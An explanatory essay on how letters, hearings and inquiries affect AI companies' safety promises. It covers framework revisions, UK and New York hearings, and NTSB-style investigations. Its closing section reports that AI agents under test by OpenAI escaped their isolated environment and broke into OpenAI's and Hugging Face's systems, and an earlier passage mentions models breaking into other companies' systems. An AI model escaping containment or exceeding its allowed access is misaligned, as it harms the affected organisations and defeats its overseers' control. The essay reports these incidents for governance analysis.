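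An executive has some grounds for discounting a bad grade, because the indicators include whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and how it has engaged with proposed safety regulation. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. This doesn't make the rest of the index wrong, but it gives xAI or Mistral an easy way to dismiss an F. They would find it harder to dismiss a complaint about one broken promise.

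### The letter to Google DeepMind

On August 29, 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in a letter of breaking a promise it had made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The signatories came from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and included former defence secretary Des Browne. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of a committee, and could not require Google to reply.

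According to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Google had committed in Seoul to test models before deploying them, to be open with the public about its testing, and to disclose how outsiders such as governments took part. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. About three weeks later, it published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. The letter called the card minimal and said it had no substantive detail about outside testing. Google had also declined to tell journalists whether AISI, the British government's testing body, had taken part in the testing.

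Google had released the model as an "experimental" preview, which raised the question of whether the promise applied yet. PauseAI UK argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI used a similar defence that year when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that this was "not a frontier model". Voluntary promises rarely define every term, and nobody has the authority to settle what they mean, so a company can keep disputing their scope indefinitely.

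The letter demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public gains access to a model, set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with exact dates. PauseAI UK secured coverage in TIME on the day of release by giving the magazine the letter in advance, and Fortune covered it later.

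A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied the same day. The company stood by its testing and reporting, said it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments, and added that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This was mostly a denial. The statement Nolan quotes contains no definition of deployment, no timetable and no testing dates. But Google did name AISI, which it had earlier refused to do. This one-sentence disclosure responded directly to the letter, so the letter very probably prompted it.

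The letter didn't prompt the longer technical report on Gemini 2.5, which Google published in late June, two months before the letter. Google had said in May that this report would come with the final version. One AI governance expert had called the six-page card "meager" in the spring, and such criticism may have led Google to publish sooner, but Google may have planned the fuller report all along.

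Evidence about Google's later models is less direct. The Future of Life Institute raised Google DeepMind's grade for information sharing from a C in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in the same area fell slightly. The higher grade is consistent with Google having become more open, but it combines ten indicators, including system prompts, incident reporting and public policy, so it can't show that Google now publishes a safety report on the day it releases a model. Even if Google does, the cause would be unclear, because the EU and California were both introducing disclosure rules at the time.

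Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' voluntary cooperation with government testers as an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. If so, Google had a reason to mention AISI that had little to do with PauseAI, because the audience that mattered was legislators, 60 of whom had just signed a letter.

### Does scrutiny teach companies to promise less?

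Critics of this kind of oversight can argue from the Gemini letter that if every precise commitment leads to hostile headlines, lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer ones. Google was criticized because it had promised something fairly specific. A company that had promised nothing would have received no letter, and one that had promised to publish reports "when appropriate" could have dismissed it.

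*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether promises have become weaker. Zhu collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, what would follow from a bad test result, or how firmly it bound the company, as replacing "we will" with "we may" would.

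Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), companies weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to just under half of all material changes. But counting changes gives them equal weight, and a new commitment to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost commitment to stop training.

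Zhu then checked what the companies had told readers about the changes in changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies. Companies had published a changelog or announcement for eight of the 12 revisions, but they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes in those eight. For about half of these unclear changes, they mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed. They did not mention the rest, which made up 30% of the material changes. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The other four revisions were xAI's, and it published no account of any of them.

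Google DeepMind is one of the clearest examples. Its framework had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The revised version kept the acceleration criterion but dropped the number, although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

A Claude language model did the first round of coding for these figures, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and other language models checked the results. No second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes matched well on which way commitments had moved but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

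So companies have often weakened their promises, as the objection predicts, but Zhu does not test whether scrutiny caused this. In a rough comparison of the counts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which probably receive the most outside attention, weakened 156 existing commitments and strengthened 33, so 83% of these changes were weakenings. For Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI together, the share was 63%. The difference may be an effect of scrutiny, but the most closely watched companies also tend to have the most demanding frameworks, and therefore more to cut.

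The timing of the revisions, if anything, suggests that accountability doesn't make companies weaken their commitments. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their published frameworks within 30 days, and it can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If accountability led companies to retreat, weakenings should have become more common after that. Across all 12 revisions, they made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards. Twelve revisions are too few to settle the question, and companies may have trimmed their promises before the law took effect.

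Companies had other reasons to retreat. A promise to pause is easy to keep while dangerous capabilities are years away and much harder once a model is close to having them. Competitors may have made no such promise. Some early commitments were probably just badly drafted, so weakening their text may not make anyone less safe. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies list and explain their changes.

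Defenders of public scrutiny reply that the public can see when a company weakens a promise. The July 2026 index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and Axios covered the retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If the companies had never made the pledges, there would have been no retreat to report. The original pledges also give legislators a list of measures the industry once considered feasible.

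This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody compares the documents. Few journalists will compare two 40-page frameworks, and Zhu's results suggest that those who rely on the announcement will miss much of what changed. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a log of edits to AI companies' policies for this reason. It would be simpler if companies published marked-up copies. Anthropic has done so for five of its framework revisions, but not for its largest, in which Zhu counted 56 changes that weakened the framework and 4 that strengthened it. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to list every changed commitment, and Zhu argues that both should.

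A scorecard's grading method can also discourage companies from weakening their commitments. If it checks only whether companies kept their promises, they can raise their scores most easily by promising less. Stelling and colleagues grade the promises against an outside standard, so a company that deletes a number from a threshold should lose marks. But an index that covers many subjects can dilute the penalty. Between the two editions of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause unilaterally, and the July edition urged the company to reverse the decision. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose from a C+ to a B-, and the index credited the company for a comparatively detailed document that included commitments to outside audits.

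## What do hearings get from executives?

When 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise, a spokesperson replied with a short statement that left most of their demands unanswered. A witness at a hearing can't avoid questions so easily, because members can ask again after an evasive answer, and that answer is also on the record.

### From the invitation to the follow-up

Committees invite or summon witnesses weeks before a hearing. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the "final panel" of its AI inquiry on July 8, 2026, according to the transcript in its *Oral evidence* (2026). After company leaders and former staff issued a series of public warnings about AI in September, the committee arranged another session. It wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on September 22, gave them a week to say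 whether they would come, and set the hearing for October 13. It also asked for written answers in advance, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

Not every legislator can call a hearing. Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats, who were in the minority, could only ask Speaker Mike Johnson for one with AI chief executives, The Next Web reported.

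A company called to a hearing decides whom to send, unless the committee insists on a particular person. Legislators usually want the chief executive and often get a policy specialist. This matters because much of the harm that the executives in Fisse and Braithwaite's study described was personal, including humiliation in the witness box. A head of European policy may be humiliated at a hearing, but probably doesn't decide when a model is released.

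Written questions often produce more useful answers than oral ones, because staff have time to look things up. In 2025, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology firms how they were preparing for system failures and what they thought of proposed AI legislation, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. The Treasury Committee (2025) published the replies on October 9, eight days after its deadline, so anyone could compare them.

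A hearing probably has its best chance of changing a company's decision while the company is preparing for it. Suppose a committee asks who approves the release of a model and what happens if the safety team objects. Someone in the company has to find out. If the answer is embarrassing, executives have a few weeks to change the practice, and their witness would much rather announce a new rule than defend the lack of one. But that is only enough time for small changes, such as publishing a policy or releasing a nearly finished feature sooner. The company can also spend those weeks rehearsing careful answers instead of changing anything.

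What a witness says at a hearing becomes public evidence. Commons committees seldom put witnesses under oath, but some American bodies do. An oath discourages lying, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer answers that are too general to be false.

Legislators also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer. The Next Web reports that no regulator caught any of the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, and that the public learned of them from the companies. Committees therefore often call former employees, who can say whether the company's account matches what they saw.

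After the hearing, the committee can send more questions, call the company back or publish a report. It can also advise the government directly, as an Australian committee did in a letter to the prime minister on October 12, 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### London, October 13, 2026

The committee asked ten questions in its letters. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), they covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives who authorise a release should be personally liable. LBC adds that MPs asked whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems and signs that people were losing control of them.

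Four former employees and several senior officials also gave evidence. Byrne told Wired that he wanted to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. So he wanted material to support legislation at least as much as concessions from the witnesses.

MPs got something close to a concession when they asked what the companies would do if AISI or one of the security and intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) warned that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would check the warning immediately and treat it as a top priority. He added that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could halt deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, who holds a similar post at Anthropic, said his company would withdraw a model from the market if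 any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports both answers. Booth-Smith's sounds firmer because he said Anthropic would withdraw a model, while Duff Gordon said only that OpenAI could stop or withhold one, though the Polish translation may exaggerate the difference.

Both men added that they could not always switch a model off. Other companies sell access to some of the developers' models and run them on their own servers, where the developers lack full control. This limits what the developers can do, but they negotiate the contracts with those companies. MPs could ask whether the contracts let OpenAI or Anthropic demand a shutdown and, if not, why the two developers signed them.

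Under these statements, the companies would make the most important judgement, which is whether the evidence is convincing. The Society for Computers & Law reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that each developer applies its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold. An agency would also need enough access to gather evidence. Only a month earlier, according to Semafor, Anthropic had refused to submit its latest model to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed at the hearing that his institute could not stop a release.

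Still, the statements have some value. If AISI warns about a model and Anthropic keeps selling it, Byrne can read Booth-Smith's words back to the company. But he would have to know about the warning, and intelligence agencies seldom publish theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI said what they would do when faced with an expensive decision, but neither gave anything up at the hearing.

OpenAI had made a costly decision before the hearing by scrapping the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Duff Gordon called this evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He said the model did not refuse enough requests and that its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developers intended, had not progressed enough. Nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI made the decision because of the committee. But a hearing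 lets a company's witness cite its past restraint, which may make delaying another release slightly more appealing.

The companies disagreed about binding rules. Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory. Duff Gordon said some should be, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a mandatory framework when asked directly, and said his company's priority was work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta said Britain already had a starting point in its regulators for particular sectors.

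The hearing seems to have revealed these positions without changing them. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules by mid-September, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative*, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was publicly calling for regulation before the committee sent its letters. Sherman had told another parliamentary committee in February that Britain's approach was "really thoughtful and sensible", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

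Even so, having all four positions on the record at once helps legislators. A company can't easily claim that the industry would find binding rules unworkable when two of its largest rivals have just accepted some. This should raise the probability of legislation, which is *p* in Segerson and Miceli's model. Support for regulation can also be self-interested, because rich companies can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than small ones, as TechRadar notes.

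Byrne arguably got his most useful answer from an official. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, confirmed that the whole British regime was voluntary for the moment. At about the same time, the head of MI5 was warning that AI could transform biological weapons. Byrne used both statements to argue for legislation, which his committee's November report then proposed.

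### New York, October 5, 2026

The New York City Council had held a hearing eight days earlier. All 51 members sat together, which is rare, and the session lasted nearly ten hours. According to Council Speaker Julie Menin, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own'* (2026), Meta agreed to attend in late September, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Menin has an interest in making the threat look effective, but her account is plausible, because a company that expects to lose a fight over a subpoena gains little by starting one.

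The witnesses testified under oath. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while the other three companies sent policy staff. The Council also heard from former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

Menin asked the four companies for a specific pledge. She wanted them to promise not to release a model if it failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders whom the company had not chosen. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) gives their answers:

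- Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said the company would not release models that it did not consider safe. She said that outside testers and the American and British governments took part in its evaluations, and that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again.
- Graham said Anthropic had spent four years working on how to quantify risks and published its estimates for certain threats. He called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process.
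- Shane Cahill of Meta described several layers of safety measures and, when asked to quantify the risks, said he did not want to be imprecise.
- Alice Friend of Google said the company had frameworks for detecting dangerous capabilities, but that nobody had a rigorous enough scientific basis for giving precise probabilities of some catastrophes.

None of these answers commits to Menin's pledge. Dwyer's comes closest, but she replaced "fails a test" with "we do not consider safe", which leaves the decision with OpenAI. Menin's wording would have let an outsider's test result decide, and the companies would have given up far more by agreeing to it than by attending the hearing.

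No careful company could have accepted the pledge as worded, because developers run internal tests to find failures, fix them and test again, and almost any model fails some test before release. Menin might have done better to name one danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and ask what test result would stop a release. The witnesses would have found it much harder to explain refusing to answer that.

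She also asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, concluded that none of them could, and called the answers "troubling at best". Friend's reply was frustrating but probably accurate, and a made-up number under oath would have served the Council worse. Dwyer conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough. Before the hearing, OpenAI told the Council in a letter that strengthening safeguards "can mean pausing training", according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*.

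The Council had called a fifth company, SpaceX, which has made the Grok models since Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI into it in February 2026. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceX answered the Council's subpoena with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The Council then gave formal notice that it would ask the New York State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena. Two days later, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to Menin in TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*.

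The cause of this change of course is unusually clear. SpaceX had refused an invitation and then a subpoena, but it gave way within days of a credible threat of court action, and no other explanation is obvious. However, the Council was using its power to compel evidence, and SpaceX only had to provide a witness.

On October 16, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceX's senior director of global government affairs, testified by video. ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026) reports that she avoided commenting on the dismissal of Devin Kim, an early employee of the AI division. Kim had told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin said she had used Grok to produce sexualised images of her own face within seconds, and that the company's testimony was not credible. Kim's evidence and her own test of Grok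 allowed her to challenge the company's claim to focus on safety. ABC Color reports no promise from SpaceX to change Grok.

Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, responded by promising to keep pushing for legislation. The Council was already considering ten AI bills, all of them still proposals in early October. One would ban the sale or deployment of certain AI models in the city unless outsiders had validated them and a human operator could shut them down, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Others would protect whistleblowers, require disclosure of some safety incidents and let people sue companies that failed to guard against foreseeable misuse.

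In November, the Council voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to set individual prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The vote shows that the Council can pass rules about algorithms, but this law does not address dangerous models.

### Instagram Kids

Neither October hearing led to a reported change in a model. In two earlier cases, both concerning children, companies changed a product around the time of a hearing.

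In early 2021, Facebook was developing a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May, 44 American attorneys general urged it to abandon the plan, but the company continued. On September 14, the Wall Street Journal published leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, including evidence that it made some girls feel worse about their bodies. On September 27, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that the company was pausing the project. Three days later, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified before a Senate subcommittee about the harm to young users.

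The leak is a better explanation for the pause than the hearing. It supported a general worry about children with evidence from the company's own researchers. It also prompted the senators' questions, so it could easily have caused both the hearing and the pause. Facebook did have a reason to pause before the hearing, since Davis would have faced much harsher questioning if the company had still been building the product. But the attorneys general had more legal power than the subcommittee, and their letter alone had not been enough to bring about a pause.

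The hearing may well have influenced when Facebook announced the pause. If no executive had been due to testify, the company might have waited for the coverage to fade. Affecting the timing is a smaller effect than causing the decision, but a pause can last for years. When Mosseri testified in December, he declined to promise that Instagram would never build the product, yet the company had still not launched it when it introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024.

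Facebook also gave up less by pausing Instagram Kids than it might seem. The product had no users and earned nothing. Delaying a possible source of future users was a sacrifice, but a developer that withdraws a popular model gives up money it is already making.

### Chatbots and minors in 2025

On September 16, 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on harm from AI chatbots. The witnesses included parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. No company executive testified. The chatbot developers OpenAI and Character.AI announced new protections for minors that autumn, but the hearing was one of many pressures on them.

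| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son |
| August 26, 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son |
| September 2 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots and children |
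| September 16 | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers; the Senate hearing takes place the same day |
| September 29 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 13 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
| October 28 | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| October 29 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

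OpenAI had promised parental controls two weeks before the hearing and one week after the Raines sued, so the lawsuit is a much more likely cause of that promise than the hearing. The announcement about age estimation is harder to judge. OpenAI published it on the day of the hearing, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, but such a system takes longer than a day to design. The senators probably influenced the date of the announcement and perhaps what it covered. The lawsuit and the FTC's orders gave OpenAI reasons to do the work even without a hearing.

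The FTC's orders only compelled evidence. But unlike the Senate subcommittee, the FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so executives had to consider how it might use their answers.

Character.AI gave up more, because it removed its main feature for all users under 18. Its chief executive said they made up less than 10% of users, which limited the loss. The company acted six weeks after the hearing but only one day after senators introduced a bill that would have banned the service for minors. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. By then the company also faced several lawsuits from parents who blamed the service for their children's deaths, which gave it a strong reason to make the change.

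The hearing may have contributed indirectly by helping to produce the bill. About two weeks after the hearing, two senior Republican senators wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI to ask about age checks, content restrictions and incident reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025). The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025) scheduled its own chatbot hearing for November 18. Because so many pressures came at once, nobody outside Character.AI can say how much each one mattered, but lawsuits and the prospect of a ban look stronger than a hearing the company did not attend.

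### How often do committees get what they ask for?

Case studies tend to pick hearings after which some change followed. The best-known attempt to count results more systematically is Benton and Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013). They tracked what became of recommendations made by seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010, and interviewed people who had worked on or with the committees.

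The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes also succeeded. These rates are higher than one might expect for bodies that can't give orders. However, the committees may not have caused all the changes, because a committee may recommend what a minister already plans to do.

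Benton and Russell also argue that counting recommendations misses much of a committee's influence. Committees expose failures, bring evidence together and draw attention to neglected subjects. Officials also prepare policy more carefully because they expect to be questioned. A hearing might have the same effect on a company as it prepares.

But the study measures governments, so its 40% figure isn't direct evidence about companies. Ministers sit in Parliament and depend on its support, whereas OpenAI could ignore every recommendation without breaking a law or convention. The finding about small and large changes probably applies to companies too, since they also prefer concessions that are easy to make.

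There seems to be no comparable study of what companies do after congressional hearings, let alone of whether they delay or withdraw products. It would be difficult to isolate a hearing's effect, because legislators summon companies that are already in trouble. A company that reforms after a hearing has usually also faced a scandal, lawsuits and worried investors, as Facebook and Character.AI had. Researchers would need to compare such companies with others in similar trouble that legislators happened not to call, and to look for changes made before the hearing as well as after it.

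## Do inquiries that can only recommend lead to safer conduct?

A hearing mostly records what a company is willing to say about itself. An inquiry may include hearings, but its investigators also work out what caused a failure and publish recommendations addressed to named parties.

Once investigators know why something went wrong, they can ask a company to make a specific repair, and others can later check whether it did. Menin's request in New York was too broad to check this way. But inquiries are slow and usually begin after the harm, and the company under investigation often holds most of the evidence.

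### Crash investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the strongest example of a body that investigates and recommends. It covers civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It cannot order a company to change anything, but its investigators can enter a crash site, take and test the wreckage, and subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers usually help because they know the aircraft best, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. US law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for companies.

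The NTSB can make recommendations at any point in an investigation. According to its *Safety Recommendations* page, the board then monitors each recommendation until closing it, usually after several years. Recipients write back to explain what they have done, and the board assigns a status. Under its *Status Definitions*, "Closed–Acceptable Action" means that the recipient has done what the board asked, and "Closed–Exceeds Recommended Action" means that it has done more. If the board thinks the response is inadequate, it can close the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". Anyone can look up the recommendations and their statuses in a public database, so a recommendation stays on the public record even if the recipient ignores it.

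The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the board's acceptance rate at 82.2% for 2008, about twice the rate that Benton and Russell found for House of Commons committees. The rates for every year from 1988 fall between 80.5% and 82.5%. Separate annual rates would normally vary more, so these are probably cumulative. The figures are also nearly two decades old.

### Why the acceptance rate flatters

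An acceptance rate gives easy and hard recommendations equal weight. Suppose investigators recommend that a railway make eight changes to its manuals and buy two safety systems that cost $1 billion each. If the railway changes the manuals but refuses to buy the systems, it has accepted 80% of the recommendations, but most of the danger may remain.

The rate also includes recommendations that a regulator made compulsory. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation, found that about 80% of the board's aviation recommendations since 2000 (1,396 of 1,752) went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule for every airline.

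In September 2022, for example, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. NTSB investigators found that part of the tail's control mechanism had come apart, and the FAA ordered operators to inspect that part. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* now lists stronger maintenance procedures for the aircraft among the board's successes. The board deserves credit for finding the cause, but an inspection is cheap, and operators had to carry it out because the FAA required it.

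Expensive recommendations can take much longer. In August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, and four people died. The following year, the NTSB recommended a system that would stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. Railways objected to the cost, and for decades the Federal Railroad Administration did not require one on most lines. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress made the technology compulsory on many main lines, and railways finished installing it in December 2020.

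That was 50 years after the original recommendation. In the meantime, the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which about 300 people died. The board's work still mattered, because legislators who wanted to act after the Los Angeles crash had a well-developed proposal to adopt. But most railways did not pay for the system until the law required it.

More recent counts also show that regulators often resist recommendations. The Arnolt Center reports that over 25 years, nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA ended with an unacceptable response or were replaced by a new one after another crash. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. These figures aren't directly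 comparable with the 82%, since they cover particular recipients and may count unfinished work differently.

Some refusals of NTSB recommendations may be reasonable. The 2008 version of the *Status Definitions* page acknowledged that the board does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, which a regulator has to consider. The board tends to see delay as the problem. In January 2026, it issued 50 recommendations after investigating a midair collision near Washington that had killed 67 people a year earlier. Six months later, it complained that many serious safety gaps remained, although it credited Congress with significant progress.

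Most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations go to a regulator that can enforce them, but neither Britain nor the US federal government has a comparable regulator for frontier AI. AI oversight bodies may also find evidence harder to obtain. Crash investigators can seize wreckage, but the records of an AI incident may exist only on the developer's servers.

### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

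The US Cyber Safety Review Board is a closer comparison because it investigated a technology company and could not compel evidence. The secretary of homeland security set it up in February 2022 under an executive order, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. Its members were government officials and security experts from private companies.

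In summer 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to CIO Dive. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated with Microsoft's cooperation and published its report in April 2024. The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It blamed a series of avoidable errors and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

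The investigation had already led to one correction. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained the digital key they used. It told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but left it online. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) records that Microsoft corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The correction required little of Microsoft, but people without access to the investigation would have struggled to show that the original explanation was wrong.

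The board also made a recommendation that would be expensive to follow. It said Microsoft should publish a plan and timetable for security reforms across the company, and consider pausing new features for its cloud products until security had improved substantially.

Microsoft responded quickly. In May 2024, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features. The same day, the company said it would base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards its security goals, according to CFO Dive. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security, which printed the board's report in the hearing record. Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and said Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Committee members had a detailed account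 of Microsoft's failures before he spoke, whereas the legislators who questioned AI companies in October 2026 mostly lacked one.

The change to executive pay was limited. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, the security review would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of each bonus. Nadella asked Microsoft's directors to reduce his bonus for that year, and they cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

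On June 13, the day Smith testified, Microsoft also postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity. It had planned to launch the feature five days later but did not release it widely until April 2025. Security researchers had shown that Recall protected the screenshots poorly, which explains the delay better than a report about email does. But launching on schedule would have badly undermined Smith's testimony, so the report and the hearing may have made the decision easier.

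Some of the other reforms also had earlier causes. Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative, which contained most of the changes, in November 2023, when the board had begun its review but was months from publishing. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken into its executives' email, which gave it another reason to act. The board's report probably explains why Microsoft expanded the programme and changed executive pay when it did. Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to listen, because the US government was a victim of the intrusion the board reviewed and one of Microsoft's most important customers.

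The evidence on whether the reforms lasted is mixed. Joyce (2024), a board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort at Microsoft, but he was writing only days after the report came out. That September, Microsoft said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme, and it published further progress reports in 2025. But in July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in its SharePoint software that Microsoft's first patch had not fully fixed. The same month, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. Microsoft stopped the practice within days.

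Neither episode proves that the reforms failed, because even a careful company of Microsoft's size will have breaches. An independent follow-up could have compared its practices before and after the report, but the Cyber Safety Review Board could not do one. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Homeland Security Department's advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies at the time. The board depended on an executive order, and a memo was enough to dismiss its members, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take a new law because Congress created it by law.

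### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21 and within days faced pressure to explain more. On July 23, members of Congress introduced two bills, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). One would require developers to keep the ability to shut down powerful models and let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The other proposed independent audits and incident reporting. Executives at other AI companies wanted more details, and on July 24 OpenAI promised to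 publish a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

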